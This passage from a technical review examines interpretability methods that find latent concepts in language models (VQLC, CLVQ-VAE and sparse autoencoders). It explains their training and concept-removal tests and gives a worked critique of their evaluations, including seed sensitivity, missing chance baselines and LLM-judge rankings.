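A common remedy is to revive unused vectors by moving them to where the data is. *NSVQ* traces this practice to the audio models Jukebox and SoundStream. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets an unused vector to an average of recent encoder outputs and reports better reconstructions. VQLC also revives unused vectors. Moving $e_3$ to (1, 0), for instance, would make it the nearest vector to the medical use of "sick" and reduce that token's loss to zero. However, a revived vector can also split a group that already made sense, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for meaning.

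During training, VQLC also samples from the five closest codebook vectors instead of always taking the closest, which spreads the updates over more of them. The codebook starts from centroids found by k-means. With random starting points, only 9 to 29 of the 400 vectors were in use across four tests, compared with 332 to 396 with k-means centroids.

Even then the usage can be very uneven. The VQLC team measures this with perplexity, which for codebook vectors that receive shares $p_k$ of the tokens is

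$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Perplexity is 2 when two vectors split the tokens equally and 1.38 when they split them 90% to 10%. For RoBERTa on news articles, 332 vectors were in use but the perplexity was 95.5. That is about the perplexity of 96 vectors sharing the tokens equally, so a few of these concepts must be very broad.

### From codebook vector to concept vector

After training, the tokens assigned to a codebook vector form a latent concept. VQLC recomputes the concept vector as the plain average of those tokens' vectors, because the trained codebook vector summarizes them poorly. The codebook vector is a running average that still includes outputs from earlier batches, when the encoder was different and some assignments were random. In the example, $e_2$ moved only to (3.9, 0.1), although the one token assigned to it was at (3, 1).

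The codebook vectors are also in the encoder's space. For example, the slang use of "sick" is at (1.5, 0.5) in the language model and at (3, 1) after encoding. Testing a concept by removing it from the language model's vector requires a concept vector in the language model's space. Averaging the original vectors provides one.

Each token still belongs to exactly one concept, as in LACOAT, whereas a sparse autoencoder can give a token several features at once.

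### Time and memory

The VQLC team measured the cost of the three methods on vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, a small decoder from 2024:

| Method | Tokens | Time | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LACOAT | 200,000 | – | 229 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 | 7 minutes | 17.52 GB |
| VQLC | 500,000 | 9 minutes | 2.54 GB |

The 200,000 tokens in the table are the most that LACOAT's clustering could handle. At 500,000 tokens, it would need about 1,400 GB. That many tokens form about 125 billion pairs, while comparing each token with 400 codebook vectors takes only 200 million comparisons per pass.

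VQLC is clearly more efficient than LACOAT, but the comparison with k-means is much less clear. VQLC is slightly slower than k-means, and the memory figures mix graphics processor (GPU) memory with CPU memory. Half a million vectors of 2,048 numbers take up 4.1 GB at four bytes per number, so VQLC's 2.54 GB probably leaves out most of the stored data, which can stay in CPU memory while the GPU loads one batch at a time. K-means could save memory in the same way, because it can also work in batches.

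VQLC also needs a k-means run for its starting centroids. Unless that run uses only a sample of the tokens, VQLC takes at least as much compute as k-means, so the only reason to prefer it would be better concepts.

### Removing the concepts

To test whether a concept matters to a prediction, the VQLC team removed its direction from the vector that represents the whole text:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

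where $v$ is the concept vector. Yu and colleagues had subtracted $v$ itself, so a longer concept vector caused a bigger change. Here only the direction of $v$ counts. Removing $v = (4, 0)$ from $h = (3, 1)$ leaves (0, 1), and so would removing $v = (1, 0)$.

The tests covered news articles in four categories, film reviews and toxic comments. VQLC caused the largest change in the model's confidence in 6 of the 9 settings in the paper's main table, which has results for RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Many of the differences between methods were small, so the number of first places overstates VQLC's lead.

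VQLC does less well on a different measure reported in another version of the paper. The team trained a classifier on the text vectors and measured how far its accuracy fell after they removed the concept. K-means caused the largest fall in many settings, and VQLC was about level with LACOAT. The team suspects that k-means places its centroids in crowded regions of the space, where removing a direction lowers accuracy a lot even if the direction has no clear meaning. If that is right, a large effect isn't good evidence for VQLC's concepts either.

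The same version includes BERT, and shows how much of VQLC's effect depends on a linear projection in its encoder. The table gives the fall in accuracy with the projection, and in brackets without it:

| Texts | RoBERTa | BERT | Qwen2.5 | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 67.92% (61.75%) | 45.83% (1.25%) | 46.08% (11.18%) | 4.57% (−2.27%) |
| Toxic comments | 30.63% (40.29%) | 66.81% (26.39%) | 43.62% (20.49%) | 7.21% (8.03%) |
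| Film reviews | 44.77% (47.66%) | 13.75% (1.05%) | 28.13% (13.72%) | 8.23% (1.44%) |

The projection increased the effect of removing the concepts in 9 of the 12 settings. It accounted for most of the effect for BERT, where removing the concepts without it hardly affected the classifier on news or film reviews. For RoBERTa, the effect was slightly larger without the projection on two of the three datasets. For Llama 2, the effect was small in every case, and accuracy rose in one.

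### Rankings by language models

The team also asked three language models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat) to rank the methods' concepts from 1 to 3 as explanations of predictions on 50 texts per dataset. It allowed ties and took the majority vote. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings.

These results also differ between versions of the paper. In the version that measures accuracy, VQLC came first in only four settings, all on film reviews, while LACOAT came first in seven and k-means in one. For BERT, LACOAT came first on news and toxic comments, and VQLC on film reviews.

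Some of the gaps are small. On film reviews with Qwen2.5, VQLC averaged 1.72 and LACOAT 1.83, which is equivalent to moving one method by one place on about five of the 50 reviews. Other gaps are large, such as 1.30 for VQLC against 2.63 for LACOAT on film reviews with BERT.

The judges also ranked something narrower than the quality of an explanation. Their prompt included the model's prediction and described what good evidence for it would be. For a comment classified as toxic, the best evidence was profanity, slurs and insults. The judges also had to rank last any concept made up only of punctuation or words like "the", and such concepts are the main fault the team finds in k-means. A concept could therefore rank first because its words suit the label, even if the classifier relied on something else.

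The team's own examples show more clearly how the concepts differ. In one, RoBERTa correctly labelled an article about an Olympic swimming relay as sports news. The k-means concept consisted mainly of punctuation and grammatical words. LACOAT's contained sports words such as "taekwondo" and "springboard", and VQLC's included "freestyle" and "Thorpe", a swimmer's name. VQLC's concept is the closest to the article, but LACOAT's may explain the label better if RoBERTa treats all sports alike.

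In another example, RoBERTa labelled an article about British students' spending on drink as world news instead of business news. VQLC's concept included "Venezuela" and "Exports", and the team concludes that RoBERTa associated $1.8 billion and the mention of a country with geopolitics. One could test this by changing the sum or removing the country and seeing whether the label changes.

VQLC seems more useful than LACOAT in one example, where Qwen2.5 correctly labelled a harmless comment about an article's rating as non-toxic. Four of the five comments from LACOAT's concept were hostile, so they make no sense as an explanation of that label. The comments from VQLC's concept were mostly civil, though one contained several insults.

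### Sensitivity to settings

VQLC has more settings to choose than k-means, and small changes to them can have a huge effect. The team varied them one at a time for RoBERTa on news articles, measuring the fall in accuracy after removing the concept:

| Setting | Values tried | Fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codebook size | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 66.50%, 34.58%, 52.42%, 67.92%, 7.00% |
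| Sampling temperature | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 19.67%, 17.67%, 4.83%, 67.92% |
| Closest vectors to sample from | 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 | 39.58%, 40.58%, 67.92%, 44.42%, 53.67% |
| Commitment weight $\beta$ | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 48.50%, 67.92%, 58.67%, 65.33%, 44.17% |

(The temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours closer vectors.)

The team presents these results as support for choosing 400 vectors, a temperature of 1, five candidates and a $\beta$ of 0.25. But it is hard to see why 100 and 400 vectors should work equally well while 200 works half as well and 500 hardly at all. More likely, much of the variation comes from differences between training runs. The team acknowledges that the random seed affects the starting centroids and therefore the final concepts. If two runs with the same settings can differ by 30 points, a lead of a few points over another method is weak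 evidence of an improvement.

Van den Oord and colleagues, in contrast, found that values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 2.0 made no real difference to their results. They judged how well their network reconstructed images and sound, and many different codebooks can do that about equally well. The effect of removing one concept depends on exactly where its boundaries lie, so that measure is probably much less stable.

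The comparison on this dataset also favours VQLC, because the chosen settings scored best or nearly best on the same model, dataset and measure. A fairer test would choose the settings on one dataset, fix them, and report averages over several seeds on the others.

All of these experiments use classifiers, or decoders that answer with a label, so each text has one prediction to explain. A model that writes a 200-word answer makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction could have its own salient words and concepts. VQLC has no way to combine these into an explanation of the whole answer, and the team leaves text generation to future work.

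## CLVQ-VAE and concepts that span two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, which Ankur Garg, Xuemin Yu and colleagues first posted in 2025, introduces CLVQ-VAE (cross-layer VQ-VAE). This method takes a word's vector at a lower layer and predicts the same word's vector at a higher one, whereas VQLC's decoder rebuilds the vectors its encoder received. For BERT and RoBERTa, the two layers are 8 and 12. As in VQLC, the training words that share a codebook vector, or code, form a latent concept.

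### How information persists between layers

A transformer layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{att}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{ff}}$$

where $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{att}}$ comes from attention and $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{ff}}$ from the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. If the vector for "superb" encodes praise at layer 8, it will still do so at layer 12 unless a layer in between cancels that information.

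A method that analyses each layer separately will therefore find many concepts more than once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, tested this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers. On an 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, which suggests that many features repeat across layers.

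However, Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most features drift substantially from layer to layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in some models, neighbouring layers add vectors that point in partly opposite directions, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network.

Training on several layers also doesn't guarantee concepts that depend on several layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers at a time. The features' weights were spread over nearly all eight, but when they blanked out the input from one layer at a time, they found that a typical feature's activation depended on only about two.

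CLVQ-VAE's encoder receives only layer-8 vectors, so its codes depend directly on that layer alone. Layer 12 is used only during training. A CLVQ-VAE concept is therefore a group of layer-8 vectors, and training favors groupings that help predict layer 12.

### Copying a layer or predicting a later one

The two targets can favour different groups. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, one for topic and one for sentiment. At layer 8, topic is 3 or −3 and sentiment is 1 or −1. At layer 12, topic is 1 or −1 and sentiment is 4 or −4. With only two codes, the codebook can record topic or sentiment, but not both. The table gives the squared error per word for each choice.

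| Words grouped by | Copying layer 8 | Predicting layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | 1 | 16 |
| Sentiment | 9 | 1 |

A codebook that copies layer 8 does best by grouping words by topic, and one that predicts layer 12 does best by grouping them by sentiment. If the classifier's output depends on sentiment, the second codebook is more useful for explaining it.

Some experimental evidence supports prediction as a target. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward network active at a time. Each feed-forward network's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. They trained one sparse network to copy this output and another to predict it from the feed-forward network's input. The average cosine similarity between a known vector and the closest learned one was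 0.465 for copying and 0.709 for prediction.

Korznikov and colleagues think copying allows solutions that add up to the right output but don't correspond to the model's real units. Prediction rules out many of these solutions because the network also has to reproduce how the output depends on the input. The result is encouraging for CLVQ-VAE, but their test covered a single feed-forward network, while CLVQ-VAE predicts across four whole layers.

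### An encoder that changes the vector by degrees

CLVQ-VAE's encoder mixes the original vector $x$ with a transformed version of it:

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b), \qquad \alpha = 0.5\,\sigma(a)$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $a$. LN (layer normalisation) rescales a vector so that its numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the weight $\alpha$ on the new content stays below one half. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$, the transformed vector is $(1, -1)$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, then $z = 0.6 \times (3, 1) + 0.4 \times (1, -1) = (2.2, 0.2)$.

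At the start of training, $W$ is random, so the transformed vector is noise. In the team's test on film reviews with RoBERTa, $\alpha$ began at about 0.28 and rose to 0.45 as the transformation became useful.

The limit on $\alpha$ keeps more codes in use. With it, the codebook reached a perplexity of 210.6 out of a possible 400. When $\alpha$ could rise as high as 1, perplexity was only 63.2 and the loss was no better.

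The limit also restricts how much layer 12 can change the groups. As in VQLC, a running average of the encoder's outputs determines the codes, so the target can affect them only by changing the encoder. With $\alpha = 0$, $z$ would equal $x$, and the method would essentially run k-means on layer 8, regardless of the target.

### Sampling among the five nearest codes

During training, CLVQ-VAE samples among the five codes nearest to $z$, as VQLC does. If $d_j$ is the squared distance to code $j$, the probability of picking it is

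$$p_j = \frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in \text{nearest five}} e^{-d_i/\tau}}$$

For five codes at squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the probabilities at two values of the temperature $\tau$ are:

| Squared distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\tau = 1$ | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 0.4% |
| $\tau = 2$ | 44% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 4% |

The team uses $\tau = 1$. The effect of sampling depends on the scale of the distances. If all five distances were ten times larger, sampling at $\tau = 1$ would pick the nearest code more than 99.99% of the time. Sampling may behave much like this in practice, because sampling from five codes gave a perplexity of 210.6 and always taking the nearest gave 207.1. After training, the model assigns each word to its nearest code.

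### A decoder with a second source of information

The decoder is a small six-layer transformer. It receives the sequence of codes for a sentence and predicts the layer-12 vectors. Through cross-attention, it also receives the encoder's outputs from before quantization. In principle, it could ignore the codes and predict layer 12 from these outputs alone, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the codes capture anything.

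Bypasses of this kind can be useful. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear bypass to networks that predict a feed-forward network's output, and reports better predictions with no loss in interpretability scores. The learned features in those networks still have to account for everything a linear map can't. CLVQ-VAE's bypass leads into a six-layer transformer, which is nonlinear, so its codes have no such guaranteed role.

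The team compared versions with and without the bypass by removing each sentence's most relevant code from its [CLS] vector and measuring how much a classifier's accuracy fell. A larger fall is better. The version with the bypass produced the larger fall in seven of nine settings, and its codes were more distinct from each other in eight.

The effect of the bypass differs greatly between models. With the bypass, removing a code from BERT caused a drop of 29.4 percentage points on film reviews, 16.2 on toxic comments and 9.7 on news. Without it, the drops were only 6.9, 2.4 and 0.2. RoBERTa's codes did slightly better without the bypass on film reviews and clearly better on toxic comments. RoBERTa's codes can therefore capture influential directions without the bypass, which BERT's mostly fail to do.

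It isn't obvious why giving the decoder an alternative to the codes should improve them. The encoder may learn more from the bypass, which provides exact gradients instead of the straight-through approximation. BERT's codes could then improve even if the decoder hardly used them. A more direct test of how much the decoder relies on the codes would keep the bypass after training, shuffle the codes between words, and measure how much worse the model predicts layer 12.

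### Words that change code with the label

The team's most interesting evidence for facets is that the same word can go to different codes depending on the label of its sentence. In the RoBERTa film-review model, "entertainment" goes to code 137 in a negative sentence about a film that fails as "comic entertainment", and to code 73 in a positive sentence about Tarantino's "over-the-top entertainment". Of the words assigned to code 137, 91% come from negative reviews, while 97% of those assigned to code 73 come from positive ones.

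To see how common this is, the team took words that occurred at least ten times, left out those scattered over many codes, and compared each word's most frequent code under each label. The most frequent code differed between at least two labels for 28% to 76% of content words, depending on the model and dataset.

The team doesn't report a chance level for these percentages, and it could be high. Suppose a word occurs five times in positive reviews and five times in negative ones, and each occurrence is assigned at random to one of two codes. The word's most frequent code would differ between the labels half the time. With the four news labels and five occurrences under each, it would differ between at least two labels 87.5% of the time. Differences would be much less common for words with more occurrences or one strongly preferred code. Shuffling the labels and recounting would give the chance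 level.

A related measure has a similar problem. In RoBERTa's film-review model, an average of 69.1% of a code's words come from its more common label. The team compares this with a baseline of 50%, which is correct only for codes with many words. For a code with five words, the minimum the team allowed, chance alone gives an average of 69%.

Comparing whole sentences provides better evidence. In RoBERTa, pairs of film-review sentences with similar vocabulary had 4.26 times as much overlap in their codes when their labels matched as when they differed. For toxic comments, the ratio was 7.56. So RoBERTa's codes depend on the label. For Llama 2, which the team only prompted, the ratios were 1.05 and 1.14.

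### A facet of the word or the mood of the sentence

A word's code could change with the label because the word is used differently, or because its vector encodes the sentiment of the surrounding sentence. Some of the team's examples look like real differences in use. In the toxicity model, "far" gets one code in "As far as I know" and another in "far more better", where it is an intensifier.

"Simply" is harder to explain this way. It has the same meaning and emphatic role in "quite simply terrible" and "simply an eminently enjoyable entertainment", but its code changes with the judgement next to it.

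Language models store sentiment even on tokens that have none of their own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction that encodes sentiment. Removing it while a model classified film reviews eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. A comma is neither positive nor negative, so its vector must have carried information about the surrounding text.

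Fine-tuning probably adds to this, since it creates the single-label clusters that Durrani and colleagues found. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* uses fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and takes their vectors from layer 8 of 12, after many rounds of attention that can mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector.

One could distinguish the two explanations by counting how often commas and words such as "the" change code with the label. If they change about as often as "entertainment" does, the codes mostly reflect the sentence. One could also use sentences with mixed opinions, such as "The songs are wonderful, but the film fails as entertainment". If the code for "entertainment" reflects how the word is used, it should be negative here even if the review as a whole is positive.

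The model may well use the sentiment that leaks into a word's vector, so the leak isn't an error. But a developer who already knows that the model classified a review as positive learns only that the word's vector also appeared positive by layer 8.

In one of the team's examples of a wrong prediction, RoBERTa classified a film review as negative, though it praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando's godfather. The code for the salient word contained "fake", "parody", "lifted" and "ripped". RoBERTa seems to have treated imitation as a lack of originality rather than as impersonation.

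The concept only suggests a cause for this mistake. One could test it by replacing "imitation" with "impersonation" and seeing whether the prediction changes. Garg, Yu and Sajjad go further in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, their plain-language account of the method, and write that the concept reveals the cause.

### Removing the concepts

To compare five methods, the team removed the direction of the salient word's concept from the sentence's vector, as in the tests of VQLC, and measured the fall in accuracy. A larger fall was better. They used four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5) and three datasets (film reviews, toxic comments and news), which gives 12 settings. CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in five settings, LACOAT's clustering in three, a single-layer version of the codebook in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each.

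Winning five of 12 settings is weak evidence that CLVQ-VAE is the best method. If all five methods were equally good and the settings were independent, at least one method would win five or more about 35% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper shows how much the gaps vary. The table gives accuracy after removal, so lower is better. The single-layer codebook is the one for layer 8.

| Setting | Clustering | Single-layer codebook | CLVQ-VAE |
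| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 62.7% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 56.3% | 88.9% | 64.6% |
| BERT, film reviews | 77.6% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| BERT, toxic comments | 75.8% | 81.8% | 73.6% |

CLVQ-VAE beat the single-layer codebook in all four settings, which is some evidence that predicting a higher layer helps. The gap was 24 points for RoBERTa on toxic comments but less than 2 on film reviews, where both methods pushed accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing. The standard deviations were mostly between 5 and 13 points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

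In the latest version, the largest effect is again for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. This is the accuracy of a small new classifier that Garg and colleagues trained on layer-8 vectors. They describe the result as a 93% drop and as proof that the concept was the main trigger for the model's reasoning, but the test shows only that the classifier relied on the direction, not that RoBERTa did. For Llama 2, accuracy fell much less, by 12.0 points on film reviews, 5.0 on toxic comments and 1.4 on news.

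The fall in accuracy also doesn't require fine-grained concepts. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell to 7.7% with a codebook of 50 codes, close to the 6.1% with 400 codes. A few broad groups of positive and negative words could be enough to produce this result.

### Removing a different code

A random direction is an easy comparison, so the team added a stricter control. They removed the direction of another active code, one that the model had assigned to other words but not to the salient one. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points for the nine settings tested. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between codes in each codebook.

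| Setting | Salient word's code | Another active code | Random direction | Similarity between codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, toxic comments | 16.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| BERT, film reviews | 29.4 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 29.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.58 |
| BERT, news | 9.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 26.1 | 16.7 | −0.2 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, news | 13.4 | 17.4 | −0.1 | 0.69 |
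| Qwen2.5, toxic comments | 25.0 | 17.9 | −0.5 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 81.8 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, news | 62.8 | 44.1 | 4.0 | 0.91 |

The salient word's code mattered more than another active code in eight of the nine settings. This is the best evidence that the method picks out something specific to the sentence, especially for BERT.

For Qwen2.5, however, removing another code did at least 64% as much damage as removing the right one, and on news it did more. The similarities between codes, shown in the last column, may explain this. In the four settings where the average similarity is 0.6 or less, removing another code caused a drop of less than 5 points. In the other five, the drop was at least 16.7 points and rose with the similarity. When codes point in similar directions, removing one also removes much of what they all have in common, so part of the effect is unrelated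 to the particular concept.

The control is also easier to pass than it looks, because the team favoured replacement codes far from the salient one. Nearby codes would probably have done more damage, which would have made the test harder. A developer needs that harder test to tell whether the model used this group of words or a similar one.

### What people could infer from a word cloud

In the team's human study, 14 annotators tried to guess the model's predictions on film reviews. They guessed correctly 54.1% of the time with word clouds from LACOAT-style clusters and 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's concepts. Their average confidence was also higher with CLVQ-VAE, at 8.4 out of 10 compared with 6.0.

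However, the study used only 19 reviews. The 14 annotators nearly always agreed about CLVQ-VAE's word clouds (Fleiss' kappa 0.86), so having that many adds little information. The result is roughly equivalent to 15 correct guesses out of 19 for CLVQ-VAE and 10 for clustering.

About half of the model's predictions in the study were wrong. The team concludes that annotators could recover the prediction even in those cases, but the overall match rate of 78.2% doesn't establish this. Annotators who matched every correct prediction would have needed to match only about 56% of the wrong ones to reach that rate. Testing the conclusion would require separate match rates for correct and wrong predictions.

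The task also rewards codes that separate positive words from negative ones. A word cloud full of praise makes "positive" easy to guess, whether the salient word was itself praise or only took on the sentiment of its sentence.

### The 66.7% from language-model judges

The team also had four language models rate each method's concepts as explanations of a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE had a "win rate" of 66.7%, which Garg and colleagues describe as the judges choosing it about two-thirds of the time. That description could give the impression that CLVQ-VAE beat all the other methods in two-thirds of cases.

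The figure is the share of pairwise comparisons a method won. For each setting, the team averaged the method's ratings and counted how many of the three other methods had a lower average. A method that came second in every setting would beat two of the three others each time, so it would also have a win rate of 66.7%.

The average ratings were close, at 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.82 for the single-layer codebook and 1.68 for clustering, and all were below 2, which stood for "fair". The judges ranked the methods consistently on toxic comments but agreed little on news. Their instructions included the predicted label, as in the rankings of VQLC, so a concept could score well just by fitting that label.

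## Sparse autoencoders and tokens with several features

LACOAT, VQLC and CLVQ-VAE assign each vector to exactly one group, although a vector usually holds several kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes each vector as a sum of features, each with a direction and a strength, so one token can have many features.

Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its vectors, so the concepts have to share neurons. An SAE is meant to recover a separate direction for each concept.

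### Splitting one vector into features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, use the standard design. From a vector $x$, an encoder computes a list of feature activations, which are never negative:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

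$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $M$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. For GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, Minegishi and colleagues mostly used 24,576 features. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The second term penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy each number in the vector into its own feature, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

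Suppose an encoder model's vector for "match" has two numbers, one for sense and one for grammatical role. An SAE has four features with the directions (1, 0) for fire, (−1, 0) for games, (0, 1) for subjects and (0, −1) for objects. The SAE's encoder uses the same directions, and its biases are zero.

| Sentence | Vector | Fire | Game | Subject | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The match burned my fingers | (3, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
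| She struck a match | (3, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The match ended without a winner | (−3, 2) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| They watched the match | (−3, −2) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

For the first sentence, the encoder computes 3, −3, 2 and −2, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0, 1) to get (3, 2) back. "Match" in the first sentence shares the fire feature with the second sentence and the subject feature with the third, but has no active features in common with the last. The SAE records both sense and role, whereas clustering into two groups could separate the tokens by only one of them.

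The penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate activations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact reconstruction of the first sentence has a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while activations of 2.95 and 1.95 have a lower loss of 0.495. Two later designs control activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero.

To interpret a feature, people usually read the training examples that activate it most, much as they would read the members of a cluster.

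### A test with ambiguous words

Developers usually judge SAEs by how accurately they rebuild vectors and how few features they use. Neither measure shows whether a feature has a single meaning, so Minegishi and colleagues built a test called PS-Eval. It consists of 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth.

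For each sentence, they found the feature with the highest activation on the shared word. Ideally, two sentences have the same top feature exactly when the word has the same meaning in both. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning, and F1 combines precision and recall.

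The table gives their results for three publicly available SAEs. The last two rows show what an SAE would score if its top feature never changed or always changed.

| SAE | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
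| Top feature never changes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Top feature always changes | 0.50 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The GPT-2 SAE does better than chance, but it gives 62% of the different-meaning pairs the same top feature. The other two SAEs perform at about chance. Their F1 scores are below the 0.67 that an SAE would score if its top feature never changed, so F1 is a poor guide here. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that SAEs need separate tuning for each model.

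The test is strict because it uses only the top feature. In the "match" example, the top feature always gives the word's sense. If role counted for 4 instead of 2, the top feature would be subject or object, and the first two sentences would fail the test even though the fire feature is active in both. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE mixes senses, or that it separates them in features that aren't the strongest.

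One of the published examples shows the same problem. To see what a top feature encodes, Minegishi and colleagues computed which next tokens its direction makes more likely. For "space", these included "flight" and "gravity" in the astronaut sentence, and "Layout" and "vacated" in the other. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the strongest token was "oons", which completes "balloons". This top feature seems to concern how the word might continue rather than its meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may be unrelated to the word's sense, and they suggest comparing all the active features instead.

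They also found that the SAE activations for two different meanings were further apart in cosine distance than GPT-2's vectors. They take this as evidence that the SAE makes the senses easier to tell apart. But GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so almost any two are close. The result would be more convincing if same-meaning pairs had stayed close together in the SAE.

### Results by layer and type of SAE

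Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small to compare designs. By default, the training text came from the dataset used to build the test. SAEs trained on general text instead had higher recall and lower precision.

Accuracy rose with the number of features up to about 64 per dimension, or roughly 49,000 in total, and then levelled off.

Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onward, and within a layer it was highest for SAEs trained on the output of attention. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish a word's meanings. Their conclusion is plausible, but specificity alone is weak evidence for it, because an SAE with a random top feature would have a specificity of almost 1. The attention SAE also had the lowest F1, which suggests that its top feature often changed even when the meaning stayed the same.

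ReLU had the best F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. (One appendix caption lists JumpReLU as best, contradicting the main text.) Minegishi and colleagues take the ranking as a warning, because JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. But the SAEs weren't equally sparse. ReLU had 531 active features per token on average, JumpReLU had 729 to 831, and the TopK versions had 383 or fewer. A list of 531 active features is also of little use to someone who wants to know how a model represented one word in one sentence.

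### Later tests of word senses

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked at all the active features, not just the strongest. They used 407 words from a corpus in which people had labelled each word's sense. For each feature, they divided the difference between its average activations for two senses by the spread of its activations. They called the feature sense-blind if the result was below 0.5.

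Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of active features were sense-blind in GPT-2 and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. A GPT-2 SAE with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000. This fits Minegishi and colleagues' finding that accuracy levels off, since 32,000 features are already about 42 per dimension.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that SAEs don't solve the problem of features that respond to a word's form regardless of its meaning. However, some features should ignore a word's sense, such as the subject feature in the "match" example, which responds equally to both senses. Also, because GPT-2 and Pythia are decoder models, their features for a word can't reflect clues later in the sentence.

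Their main example is a GPT-2 feature that responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They say it encodes word form. But the feature responds to 232 unrelated words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any one of those words and probably encodes something much more general. The example is better evidence against automatic labels, because Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, labels this one as intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale.

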